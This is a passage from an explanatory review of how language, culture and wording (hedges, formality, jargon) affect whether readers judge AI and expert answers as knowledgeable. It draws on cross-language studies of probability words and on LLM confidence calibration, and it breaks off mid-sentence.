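# How Language and Culture Shape Whether an AI Answer Sounds Expert

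## What it means for an answer to sound expert

Perceived expertise is how knowledgeable a reader takes the source of an answer to be, whether or not the answer is right. Psychologists have studied it in human speakers since at least the 1950s. It now matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people ask them medical, legal and practical questions in many languages. These people often cannot check the answers, so they judge them partly by their wording. Developers also train the models on people's choices between answers, so those people's preferences can affect how answers are worded for everyone else.

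Suppose someone asks what the drug ramipril does. Here are four answers that make the same claim about it:

- Plain: "It lowers blood pressure."
- Hedged: "I think it lowers blood pressure."
- Formal: "This medicine serves to reduce blood pressure."
- Technical: "It is an antihypertensive."

Whether an answer sounds expert depends partly on who reads it. A pharmacist would find "antihypertensive" an ordinary word. A patient might take it as proof of training, or as a sign that the writer does not much care about being understood. One reader could take "I think" as ignorance and another as proper professional caution. Individuals clearly differ in this, but it is harder to establish whether whole languages or cultures do.

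### Why readers fall back on style

In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) explain that laypeople usually cannot judge whether scientific information is true, but can still ask whom to believe. Deciding whom to believe is harder online, where readers cannot see the writer's face or gestures and may not find the writer's qualifications. They have to rely on cues in the text, which are features of wording or presentation from which a reader infers expertise, such as spelling, syntax and technical language.

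People admit to judging text partly by its style. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), 96% of participants agreed that they had judged posts by their content and 79% by their writing style, while only 26% said they relied on length. Such self-reports may miss a good deal, though. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), who scored AI answers over three rounds, tended to treat dense answers with many references as better, even when the references were not credible or relevant.

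It is reasonable to judge human speakers by their style. Listeners weigh how reliable the source seems and how plausible the content is, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. People who speak confidently and turn out to be wrong lose standing, so they have a reason to keep their confidence in check. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) presents this risk as the reason confidence carries information between people, and argues that training a model on what readers prefer removes it. Polished prose has similarly become a weaker sign of expertise. It once took education and editing, as *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) points out, but a language model produces it with almost no effort from the user, whatever the user knows. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) adds that a chatbot's user can assess the reply but not the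 reasoning or any intention behind it. To catch a false statement, the user needs background knowledge or the time to look elsewhere.

### The cues

Epistemic markers are words and phrases that show how sure the speaker is. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, illustrate them with answers about the capital of Mauritania. "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" contains a strengthener, a marker of certainty. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" contains a hedge, a marker of doubt, which they call a weakener. "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement with no marker.

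Directness is how openly a writer expresses a claim, an instruction or a disagreement. It overlaps with hedging. Ulmer and colleagues contrast "You misunderstood this paragraph" with "You might have misunderstood this paragraph". Someone who says "might" here may be unsure, or may be sure but polite. People hedge more towards someone of higher rank, such as a manager or a teacher, so a count of hedges includes some that show politeness rather than doubt.

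Register is the style a community expects in a given situation, such as an expert giving advice. Formality is one part of register, but *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) uses the word to mean only the level of formality a speaker chooses for a situation. For example, "You should get that looked at" and "A medical examination is advisable" give the same advice at two levels of formality.

Technical vocabulary means specialists' words used where everyday ones would do. For *How Experts' Use of Medical Technical Jargon*, Zimmermann and Jucks (2018) wrote posts about nutrition in two versions, one with Greek and Latin terms such as "antihypertensive" and one with everyday German synonyms such as "blood pressure-lowering".

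Cues such as hedging and formality can vary separately. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) measured hedging as the share of tentative words in an answer, and formality with a classifier that scores each text from 0 to 1. Tentative words made up 2.5% of the text in a GPT model's answers without web search, 1.5% in its answers with web search, and 1.0% in Google's AI search summaries. Yet the GPT model's answers were about equally formal with and without search. An experiment that compares a "confident, formal" answer with a "hesitant, casual" one therefore cannot show which difference its readers noticed.

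Style is also hard to separate from content. A model instructed to sound expert, as in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), uses more words like "crucial" and "robust", but also adds causes, risks, caveats and alternative plans. Readers who prefer the result may like it only for the extra information. Zimmermann and Jucks controlled for this better by keeping the content and average length of their posts the same, although the jargon versions also had one more complex sentence.

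### Perceived expertise, trust, reliance and accuracy

Studies of AI answers often use these four terms loosely, and a result about one can pass for a result about another.

Trust involves more than perceived expertise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines it as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help its user in an uncertain situation. Hendriks and colleagues studied trust in human experts by asking 237 people to rate a fictitious science blogger on pairs of opposite adjectives. The ratings fell into three groups, which they named expertise ("competent–incompetent"), integrity ("honest–dishonest") and benevolence ("considerate–inconsiderate"). Expertise and benevolence correlated at only 0.37, so readers can find someone knowledgeable without thinking they mean well.

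In Zimmermann and Jucks's study of nutrition posts, the 98 participants rated experts who used more jargon as more competent, but also as lower in integrity and benevolence. The gain in competence was the largest of these effects. A study that measured only how knowledgeable the experts seemed would have found the benefit of jargon and missed the drawbacks. Nearly all the participants were current or former university students, and a less educated group might react differently.

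Reliance is a user's decision to act on an answer without checking it. Zhou and colleagues measured it by showing people the opening words of a reply to a very hard geography question and asking whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Someone can rely on a source without trusting it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. The same students doubted AI but used it heavily because it was private and always available. One called it the only option when stuck at two in the morning. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they show that a trust score may poorly predict what people do. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, also warns that a trust score, high or low, cannot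 establish that a user has good judgment.

Accuracy is whether the answer is right, and none of the other three guarantees it. *Diptych* (2026) tested an AI tool for music production. After people used the tool, their judgments of recordings became longer and more technical, and they began to mention stereo width and compression, but expert support for the judgments did not rise to match.

Overreliance is relying on a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. One group of users may trust AI more than another group and still overrely on it less, if its members are better at telling when the AI is wrong. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, whether stated or implied by its wording, matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 45% confidence for each of 100 answers, about 45 of them should be correct.

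### Language, culture and country

A language is a system of words and grammar. A culture is a set of shared habits and expectations, including expectations about how an expert talks. A country is a place with its own schools, media and technology market. Any one of these can vary while another stays the same. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a question in Spanish that might come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.

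*CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of research on AI and culture, found that 72.8% of papers used language as their main proxy for culture and 22.2% used a country or region. These proxies are convenient because researchers nearly always know what language a text is in and can usually find out where a participant lives. But *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) points out that a national average hides ethnic, linguistic and religious differences. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) goes further and treats culture as something people do in particular situations, which no fixed list of facts about a nation can capture. On that view, a claim about how Germans read hedges is at best an average over many situations.

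If readers in two countries rate the same AI answer differently, the reason may be culture, but it may also be translation. German has a Greek or Latin synonym for nearly every everyday medical term, and a language without such pairs could not reproduce the contrast that Zimmermann and Jucks tested. Readers in the two countries may also understand the rating questions differently. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of European survey data, notes that when researchers test whether different groups understand survey items in the same way, they usually conclude that they cannot validly compare the groups.

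Schooling may differ too, and matching samples on it is not simple. In *How People Around the World View AI*, a 25-country Pew Research Center survey, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) counted upper secondary school as "higher" education in middle-income countries but as "lower" education in high-income ones. This makes sense for comparing groups within each country, but a "more educated" Indian and a "more educated" German may have spent quite different lengths of time in school.

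Familiarity with AI also varies between countries, but the pattern depends on how it is measured. In the Pew survey, 53% of adults in Japan had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya, and awareness rose steeply with national income. However, Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* found that 64% of people in emerging economies reported being AI-literate, compared with 46% in advanced ones. Hearing about AI and feeling competent with it could each change how someone reads a chatbot's answer.

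People in some countries favour the middle of a nine-point rating scale and people in others favour the ends, so the same opinion can come out as a 6 in one country and an 8 in another. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, reanalysed a 45-country finding that people's reported experience of love rises with economic development and then falls. Once they allowed for national differences in the use of extreme ratings, the curve shrank by about half and was no longer clearly different from a straight line. The same differences could distort ratings of how competent an AI answer sounds.

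Testing the same people in two languages removes some of these problems. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) did this with bilingual participants. This method does not fully separate language from culture, because switching languages may also bring cultural expectations with it. *Hablo Inglés y Español* describes an earlier study in which Spanish-English bilinguals of Mexican descent rated themselves as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious in English than in Spanish. Americans also rated themselves higher on these traits than Mexicans did.

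### How raters' choices become training data

Developers begin with a model trained to predict text, and usually train it further on examples of people following instructions. In human feedback training, often called RLHF, they then show raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use many of these choices to train a reward model to give higher scores to the kind of answer that raters chose, and they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. The raters' choices don't record their reasons, so if an answer won partly because it sounded sure of itself, that preference enters the training along with any preference for correct facts. Zhou and colleagues, whose American participants took plain statements as confident, expect the problem to remain under other training methods that use human preferences.

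### The chain of claims

The concern that AI models have learned one community's way of sounding authoritative rests on five claims. Any of them could be false while the others are true, so each needs its own evidence.

1. People read the cues differently across languages and cultures. If "I think" weakened an answer to the same degree everywhere, no community would be worse served than another by a single style.
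2. Raters reward the cues they know. If they chose on content alone, their own habits of speech would matter much less.
3. The rater pool, meaning the group of people whose judgments developers use in training or evaluation, is narrow. A broad pool could still produce a single style, but it would not be the style of one community.
4. The model carries the learned style into other languages. It might instead follow local habits that it picked up from text in each language before any rater saw its answers.
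5. Trust there goes wrong, so that users accept wrong answers or dismiss right ones. An unfamiliar style might also make little difference to what users do, if, like the students whom Pal and colleagues interviewed, they turn to AI mainly because it is private and available.

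## How words of doubt and certainty are read in different languages

The first question is whether people read the same cue differently in different languages. Epistemic markers, such as "very likely", are the easiest cue to test because researchers can ask people to turn each phrase into a probability and compare the numbers. Most of these studies used phrases from human experts, mainly climate scientists and writers of accounting standards. More recently, researchers have also tested phrases written by an AI.

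### Climate reports in 17 languages

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gives its probability words fixed meanings. For example, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "unlikely" means one below 33%. In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and three colleagues published a test of whether the public reads the words that way. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the survey, which covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Its 25 samples gave almost 11,000 valid responses, an average of roughly 430 each. Participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports and gave their best estimate of the probability each was meant to convey, with a lower and an upper bound.

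In every sample, people took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

This uniform result counts against a large cultural effect. If local expectations about experts greatly changed the meaning of "very likely", people in at least a few of the 25 samples should have read it as intended, or more strongly. However, the samples did not all give the same numbers. Averages of 65% in one country and 78% in another would both fit the pattern, and Budescu reports that the gap between languages shrank when the researchers changed how they presented the words. Arithmetic may also explain part of the pattern. When the right answer is above 90%, readers have much more room to guess too low than too high, so mistakes pull the average towards the middle in any language.

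The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two formats. One group saw the sentences as the panel prints them, along with the panel's table defining the words. The other group saw the range beside each word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The table below gives the share of estimates that fell within the panel's range.

| Term | Panel's meaning | Separate table | Range beside the word |
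|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

Adding the range roughly doubled agreement for the two extreme terms and brought readings in different languages closer together. Still, most people gave a number outside the range even when they could see it. Budescu thinks this is partly because the panel's definitions are narrower and more extreme than everyday usage. When the researchers based new cut-offs on how American participants ordinarily used the words, about 40% of Australian and British estimates fell within them, compared with 26% for the panel's cut-offs. Cut-offs from one country therefore worked fairly well in two others, though all three countries share a language.

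### British and Chinese readers

Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, looked more closely at Britain and China. In their first experiment, 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Jinan saw the panel's seven terms without sentences or a table. They gave the number from 0 to 100 that best matched what an expert would mean by each term. The Chinese terms came from the panel's own Chinese report.

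The report mistranslated one of those terms, using a phrase meaning "impossible" for "unlikely", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. With a corrected translation, the Chinese students still gave estimates closer to the middle of the scale than the British students did. Excluding "about as likely as not", British estimates were on average 32 points away from 50%, and Chinese estimates 20 points. The median Chinese estimate was 70% for "very likely" and only 50% for "likely". The Chinese students also agreed less on how the terms rank, and only 6% of them put all seven in the panel's order, compared with 37% of the British students.

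Even so, the choice of word mattered far more than the country. Harris and colleagues report partial eta squared, the share of variation, from 0 to 1, that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. It was 0.62 for the word, 0.06 for the country, and 0.10 for the interaction of the two, which reflects how much the gap between countries changed from word to word.

The second experiment involved 80 people in a London park and 105 in a Jinan park. The Chinese estimates were again closer to 50% on average (19 points away, against 24 for the British), but the difference was smaller than in the first experiment and was not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, gender and education. For "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely", the British estimates were closer to 50%, which a general Chinese habit of avoiding the ends of the scale would not explain. One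 British participant, thinking aloud, considered giving "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded positive.

At the top of the scale, however, the Chinese medians for "very likely" and "likely" were again 70% and 50%. The Chinese words may explain this better than anything about Chinese readers. The panel translates "likely" as *kěnéng*, which can also mean "possible", and "very likely" as *hěn kěnéng*. In an earlier study that Harris and colleagues cite, Chinese speakers used *kěnéng* for probabilities anywhere from 20% to 95%. A better translation might remove much of the gap, but a close match may not exist, since Chinese speakers in that study also came up with fewer probability phrases than English speakers. Harris and colleagues do not try to separate the effects of translation and culture. They recommend printing numbers beside the words, partly because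 numbers don't have to be translated.

### Separating translation from culture

Accounting offers a way to separate the effects of translation and culture. International accounting standards use words such as "probable" and "remote", and have an official German translation. Doupnik and Richter (2003), in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, asked American accountants to assign probabilities to the English words. Among accountants from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, 62 rated the same English words and 109 rated the German translations. Translation cannot explain a difference in how Americans and German speakers read the same English word, and culture is unlikely to explain a difference in how German speakers read that word and its German translation.

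The Americans and the German speakers differed on nine of the 16 English expressions, and the German speakers usually gave the lower probability. German speakers gave significantly different probabilities for only four English-German translation pairs, and they read the German expression as more extreme each time. The abstract of *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions* therefore describes the effect of "language-culture" as "more pervasive" than that of translation.

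Another possible explanation is that the German speakers were rating the English words in a foreign language. In two experiments with expressions from accounting standards, *Foreign language effect in accounting uncertainty expressions* (2023) found that people interpret such expressions differently in a foreign language than in their own. Some of Doupnik and Richter's results fit this explanation well. On average, Americans put "virtually certain" at 92% and German speakers put it at 86%, but German speakers also put the German translation, *so gut wie sicher*, at 92%. If German culture made people more cautious about near-certainty, the German phrase should have scored lower too. Among the 31 accountants who rated words in both languages, ratings differed for eight pairs of expressions, and each time the accountants gave the German expression the more extreme number.

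The most relevant comparison for people who ask a chatbot questions in their own language is between Americans reading English and German speakers reading German. These groups differed on eight of 21 pairs of English expressions and German translations (some English expressions have more than one translation). One of the widest gaps was between "assurance" and *Gewissheit*, which is closer to "certainty" and which German speakers put at 97%. Doupnik and Richter found that German, Austrian and Swiss accountants read the German terms nearly alike, though only eight of the accountants were Austrian.

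People within a country often disagreed more than the countries did. Among the Americans, the standard deviation (how far answers typically lie from the average) reached almost 24 points for "no longer probable", about four times the gap between the countries on "virtually certain".

Speakers of different languages can interpret carefully chosen words of doubt and certainty in almost the same way. Bocklisch, Georg and colleagues (2013), in *Do You Mean What You Say?*, compared how 147 German speakers and 21 Spanish speakers rated 12 terms chosen for their fairly clear meanings. The average ratings put all 12 terms in the same order in both languages, although the researchers had expected differences because earlier research had rated Spanish culture as less comfortable with uncertainty than German culture. "Possible" averaged 52% in German and 53% in Spanish. The largest gap was for "probable",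 at 72% in German and 59% in Spanish. With only 21 Spanish speakers, the study could easily have missed moderate differences, but it gives no sign that one group generally reads experts as more certain than the other.

### Phrases written by an AI

Climate reports and accounting standards use a small set of official terms, but a chatbot can word its doubts in hundreds of ways. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested how people read such wordings in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. They started with professionally translated multiple-choice questions that need no local knowledge. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, then worded the correct answers at four levels of confidence (lowest, low, moderate and high). The English phrases include "I guess d" and "I can say with certainty that it's b". The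 researchers kept 20 phrases at each level in each language, or 560 in all.

Terranova and colleagues recruited ten native speakers of each language through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants. Each person read all 80 phrases in their language and set two sliders for the lowest and highest probability the AI seemed to assign to its answer being right. They were asked to judge only the phrasing, not whether the answer was right. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks, between 7 and 10 readers per language remained.

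| Language | Readers kept | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Phrases with split readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 38.7% | 61.3% | 14% |
| French | 10 | 37.2% | 62.5% | 5% |
| German | 10 | 36.5% | 60.8% | 4% |
| Italian | 10 | 47.2% | 68.8% | 14% |
| Japanese | 9 | 34.3% | 59.9% | 25% |
| Chinese | 8 | 41.3% | 65.6% | 1% |
| Hindi | 7 | 39.0% | 68.0% | 13% |

The bounds are averages over all four levels of confidence. The midpoint between them is lowest in Japanese (47%) and highest in Italian (58%). The last column gives the share of phrases for which readers' ranges fell into two groups with a gap between them.

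### From ranges to a curve

Terranova and colleagues argue that a single number doesn't show how vague a phrase is, so they describe each phrase with a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. The mean is α/(α + β), and the curve narrows as α and β grow in proportion.

The instructions to readers contained the example "I am quite sure the answer is A", with a range of 60–90%. Suppose, for illustration, that a second reader gives this phrase 50–75% and a third gives it 80–95%. The fit then works like this:

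1. Use the middles and widths of the ranges to choose a starting curve. The middles average 75%, so a reasonable start is α = 6 and β = 2, which has a mean of 75%.
2. Work out how much of the area under the curve lies inside each reader's range. Here it is 69% for the first reader and 38% for each of the others.
3. Multiply these shares to score the curve: 0.69 × 0.38 × 0.38 is about 0.10. (The researchers add the logarithms of the shares, which ranks the curves in the same order.)
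4. Adjust α and β and score the new curve, and continue until no change improves the score. The best whole numbers here are α = 16 and β = 5. The shares become 91%, 41% and 37%, and the score rises to about 0.14.

The fitted curve has a mean of 76%, with some spread on either side, so "I am quite sure" would mean roughly a three-in-four chance.

This method has a weakness when all the ranges overlap. If the third reader had said 70–95%, all three ranges would include 70–75%. A curve lying entirely between those two values would get a perfect score of 1, even though no reader gave a range that narrow. The width of a fitted curve therefore depends more on how much readers disagree than on how vague each of them found the phrase. The mean is safer than the width for comparing languages.

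### Do the readers differ, or the phrases?

Terranova and colleagues found significant differences between languages at every level of confidence, and the largest were for phrases of strong doubt and strong certainty. They measured the size of the differences with epsilon squared, which is 0 when language makes no difference to how the ratings rank and 1 when it accounts for all the differences in rank. The values were 0.391 at the lowest level of confidence, 0.207 at the low level, 0.135 at the moderate level and 0.363 at the high level.

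At the lowest level of certainty, Italian and Hindi readers gave higher probabilities than readers of each of the other five languages. At the high level, Japanese readers gave lower probabilities than readers of each of the other six. At the moderate level, only two of the 21 language pairs differed. The paper is inconsistent about low-certainty phrases. According to its text, Italian and Hindi readers gave them higher values, but in its table English and German rank above Italian and Hindi. The table is probably a mistake, since the count of differences in it fits the reverse order better.

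These results do not establish that Japanese readers trust a confident phrase less. GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language, so its "high confidence" phrases in Japanese may be milder than those in English. The researchers checked a sample of the English and Italian phrases by hand, but checked those in the other languages by translating them back into English. They then had a model make the wording more natural, with different instructions for different languages.

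Some Japanese phrases were also unusually hard to interpret. Readers disagreed about whether one double hedge, which translates as "I can't assert it, but it may be a ...", means almost no confidence or a modest amount. English speakers might disagree just as much, but they never saw that phrase.

The samples are also small, with the same 7 to 10 people rating all 80 phrases in each language. A few Italians who tend to give high ratings could raise every Italian average, and adding more phrases would not correct this. All the participants reported a working knowledge of English, so they may read hedges more like English speakers than their compatriots do.

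The attention checks may have hidden some differences between languages. The researchers removed anyone who gave a high-certainty phrase a minimum below 40%, or a low-certainty phrase a maximum above 60%. This rule assumes roughly how people should read the phrases. It removed one Japanese, two Chinese and three Hindi readers, and nobody from the four European languages. These six may have been careless, but if some of them honestly read the phrases in an unusual way, removing them made the languages look more alike than they are.

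Ulitzsch and colleagues found that national habits in using rating scales distort comparisons between countries, but these habits explain only part of the Japanese result. People who avoid the ends of a scale should rate strong certainty lower and strong doubt higher. Japanese readers did rate strong certainty lower, but they also rated strong doubt lower than Italian and Hindi readers did.

If a chatbot's confident phrases come across as weaker in Japanese, a Japanese user will come away less sure, and it may hardly matter to them whether the phrase or the reader is responsible. But showing that people in different cultures read the same cue differently requires phrases that are equally strong in each language, and nobody knows whether these are. The earlier studies suggest that particular words account for much of the difference. The clearest gaps involve *kěnéng*, *Gewissheit* and the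 Spanish *probable*, while many other terms come out within a few points of each other. If readers in one country generally discounted what experts say, there would be gaps for all the terms.

Two phrases can express the same probability but differ in how expert they sound. "Unlikely" and "a small probability" can both describe an outcome with a 20% chance. In eight experiments with 4,150 participants, reported in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025), people perceived less scientific consensus behind outcomes described with negative terms such as "unlikely". A translator who replaces one phrase with the other could therefore keep the probability but change readers' impression of the expert. None of the studies that compare languages tested for this.

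### Calibration in English and other languages

How people read a phrase is only half of what makes it useful. The phrase also has to reflect how often the model is right. Terranova and colleagues tested this with 23 versions of openly available models, putting the same 1,000 questions to them in each of the seven languages. They measured a model's confidence in four ways:

- the probability that the model internally assigned to its chosen answer
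- how often it gave the same answer in ten attempts
- a percentage that it stated
- a phrase such as "possibly", which they converted into a probability using the human ratings of similar phrases.

They then calculated the expected calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. If a model is 80% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap is 20 percentage points.

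Averaged over models and methods, the error was lowest in English, and significantly lower than in every other language except French. The models also answered more questions correctly in English, which explains part of the gap. But language still made a difference after the researchers allowed for accuracy, clearly so when the models expressed confidence in phrases. *MlingConf* (2025) also found that models estimate their confidence best in English on questions not tied to a particular culture. Hedges in Hindi or Japanese may therefore be a poorer guide to whether an answer is right, even for a user who reads them exactly as other speakers of the language do.

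Terranova and colleagues tested small to medium-sized models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Calibration improved with size, so the leading chatbots may well do better, but we can't tell from this whether the gap between languages also narrows.

Models seem to interpret English probability words much as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to eleven English expressions. The models ranked them in the same order as people had in earlier studies, but usually gave somewhat higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. There is no equivalent test for the other languages. A model answering in Chinese might use *kěnéng* as Chinese readers understand it, or as a stand-in for the English "likely", in which case readers would underestimate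 its confidence.

Putting a number beside the word, as Budescu recommends for climate reports, could reduce such misunderstandings, but a chatbot's number may be wrong. Of the four measures that Terranova and colleagues compared, the percentages that models generated as confidence estimates were the worst calibrated, and they tended to be multiples of five, such as 75%. With percentages, readers of different languages might agree more closely on how much confidence an answer expresses, but the figure would often be misleading.

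## Directness, formality and technical vocabulary as signs of expertise

Readers who agree that "likely" means about 70% can still disagree about whether an expert would use the word. Linguists study how experts in a language usually write by counting hedges and other features in published texts. Psychologists test which wording readers rate highly by changing a text and asking people to rate it or its author. Most comparisons between languages rely on counts, and most of the experiments described below used a single language. The counts may not reflect what readers prefer, because experts also write to satisfy editors, lawyers and the people who trained them.

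### Hedges of doubt and hedges of courtesy

A hedge can express doubt or courtesy. Kranich and Bicsár (2012), in *These forecasts may be substantially different from actual results*, illustrate both uses with a 1999 letter to shareholders from the carmaker DaimlerChrysler. The company wrote that economic activity in North America was "likely to plateau" the following year, a forecast it could not be certain of. It also wrote "Perhaps that's why we have one of the lowest staff turnovers", where "perhaps" mainly keeps the company from sounding boastful.

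Writers can also hedge out of courtesy to the reader. Kranich and Bicsár quote a website that says someone "may have a problem with alcohol" if they think constantly about drinking, repeatedly try and fail to stop, or often drink more than they planned. Kranich and Bicsár think such a person almost certainly has a problem. They believe the author chose "may" because a reader with a drinking problem will accept it more easily than a flat diagnosis.

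Someone who takes this "may" as doubt will underestimate how much the author knows. If a writer would say "perhaps" whether they were sure or not, the word doesn't show how sure they are. *Rhetorical Candour*, a guide for academic authors, says researchers also sometimes hedge when their evidence is strong, because a clear position can feel risky, immodest or impolite.

Courtesy can replace a direct answer. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) imagine a manager asking whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. An American employee might say "No", while a Japanese colleague might show hesitation by saying "It is possible". A literal translation makes the Japanese reply sound close to a yes.

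Japanese book reviews also contain courteous hedges. Itakura (2013), in *Hedging praise in English and Japanese book reviews*, found that Japanese reviewers hedged their praise more often than English ones did. Reviewers presumably know whether they liked a book, so they are unlikely to be hedging out of ignorance. Itakura links the hedges to Japanese norms of politeness and to reviewers' wish not to commit themselves. *Evaluation in academic discourse* compared how reviewers handled criticism in 20 English and 20 Japanese reviews of linguistics books. The English reviewers relied more on praise to build rapport, and the Japanese reviewers on apology and self-denigration. Some Japanese reviewers also left a book's problems for the next generation to solve. A reader unfamiliar with these conventions might take self-denigration as an admission that the reviewer is unqualified.

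### Hedges in English and German

In *To hedge or not to hedge*, Kranich (2011) compared popular science articles in English and German. The English articles contained many more words such as "might" and "perhaps". The difference was particularly clear for words that express mere possibility, such as "maybe", whereas German writers tended to use words that express high probability, such as "probably". German translations of English articles hedged less than the English articles but more than articles originally written in German. Kranich attributes these differences to an English preference for indirectness and attention to the reader, and a German preference for directness and attention to content.

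The later study of company letters gives a closer look at where such a gap comes from. Kranich and Bicsár read about 40,000 words of each kind of letter and counted every expression that presented a claim as only possible or probable.

| Letters to shareholders | Verbs such as "we believe" | All other hedges | Total per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English originals | 58 | 47 | 27 |
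| German translations from English | 20 | 50 | 19 |
| German originals | 12 | 48 | 14 |

The American letters hedged almost twice as often as the German ones, but phrases such as "we believe" and "we expect" account for nearly all the difference. Without them, the rates are about 12 per 10,000 words in English and 11.5 in German. American executives more often presented a claim as something the company believed, but were otherwise about as tentative as German ones. American securities law may have encouraged them to write about beliefs, since it protects companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that are labeled as such and carry suitable warnings.

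Kranich and Bicsár had expected courtesy to explain the difference. A company knows its own past and present, so hedges about those are more likely to be courteous than hedges about the future. About a third of the American hedges concerned the past or present, compared with about a quarter of the German ones, but this gap was not statistically significant. The study therefore found that the two groups wrote differently but did not establish why.

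### Hedges in English and Chinese

Gai and Wang (2022), in *Correlated metadiscourse and metacognition in writing research articles*, compared three sets of 50 economics articles. British and American authors wrote one set in English, and Chinese authors wrote the other two, one in English and one in Chinese. *Exploring linguistic and cultural variations in the use of hedges* (2013) used the same design for scientific writing. This design helps separate the effect of the language from that of the author's background, much as Doupnik and Richter's study of accountants did for reading.

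British and American authors used 198 hedges per 10,000 words, while Chinese authors used 166 in English and 71 in Chinese. A general reluctance to hedge doesn't seem to fully explain the low figure in Chinese, because the gap with British and American authors was only about a quarter as large when Chinese authors wrote in English. Editors and reviewers at international journals may have asked for more hedges, or the authors may have learned to add them.

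The low figure may not be specific to hedges. Gai and Wang also counted many other expressions that guide readers or show the author's attitude, and nearly all of them were much rarer in Chinese. Pointers to other parts of an article, such as "see figure", appeared 117 times per 10,000 words in the Chinese authors' English articles but 59 times in the Chinese ones, a difference that modesty can hardly explain. Hedges made up a similar share of all these expressions in each group, at 17% in the British and American articles, 16% in the Chinese authors' English articles and 15% in the Chinese ones. The articles in Chinese may have used fewer of these expressions in general. Or the method of counting words may have lowered all the Chinese rates, since Chinese has no spaces between words.

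Deng and He (2023), in *We may conclude that*, found a gap that is harder to explain this way. They examined the conclusions of 180 English and 180 Chinese articles from applied linguistics, sociology, mechanical engineering and biology. The English conclusions contained 441 hedges and the Chinese ones 57. The reported rates are hard to compare because they are per word for English but per character for Chinese, and a Chinese word often has two characters. But even if every Chinese word had two, hedges would still have been more than three times as frequent in the English conclusions. English authors mostly hedged inferences and results, while Chinese authors mainly hedged out of politeness and humility, as when one wrote of not daring to make a hasty judgment.

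The gap is smaller when both groups write in English. Chen and Zhang (2016), in *An intercultural analysis of the use of hedging*, compared 30 conclusions by Chinese linguists with 30 by English-speaking ones. The English speakers hedged more overall, but the only type of hedge that differed significantly was the kind in which authors speak for themselves, such as "I suggest that". This resembles the "we believe" in the American company letters, and both findings could reflect how willing authors are to use "I" and "we" rather than how cautious they are. *Bridging corpus diagnostics and EAP pedagogy* also found only a small difference in speech. Chinese scholars speaking English used hedging verbs such as "think" and "suggest" 3,592 times per million words, compared with 3,823 in a reference corpus.

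Xie, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *A corpus-based comparison of stance markers in materials science research article abstracts*, found the reverse. In 1,002 English abstracts from 2023 to 2025, authors at institutions in mainland China used 9.67 hedges per 1,000 words, while authors at institutions in English-speaking countries and Singapore used 7.04. The effect was small, and the researchers grouped authors by workplace, not by first language. Set phrases contributed a good deal to the difference, appearing 185 times in the Chinese group and 83 times in the other, which suggests that some authors had learned approved formulas. Some may also have polished their English with a chatbot, which would not have affected the older studies.

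Together, these studies suggest that Chinese authors have often hedged less than English-speaking authors, particularly when writing in Chinese. But the size of the difference depends heavily on the language and the kind of text, and in one large recent sample Chinese authors hedged more.

### How readers respond to hedges

English-speaking experts hedge a great deal, but English readers do not clearly reward them for it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people, recruited mainly in Europe and North America, to rate 18 findings from psychology and medicine. Each finding appeared in one of three forms:

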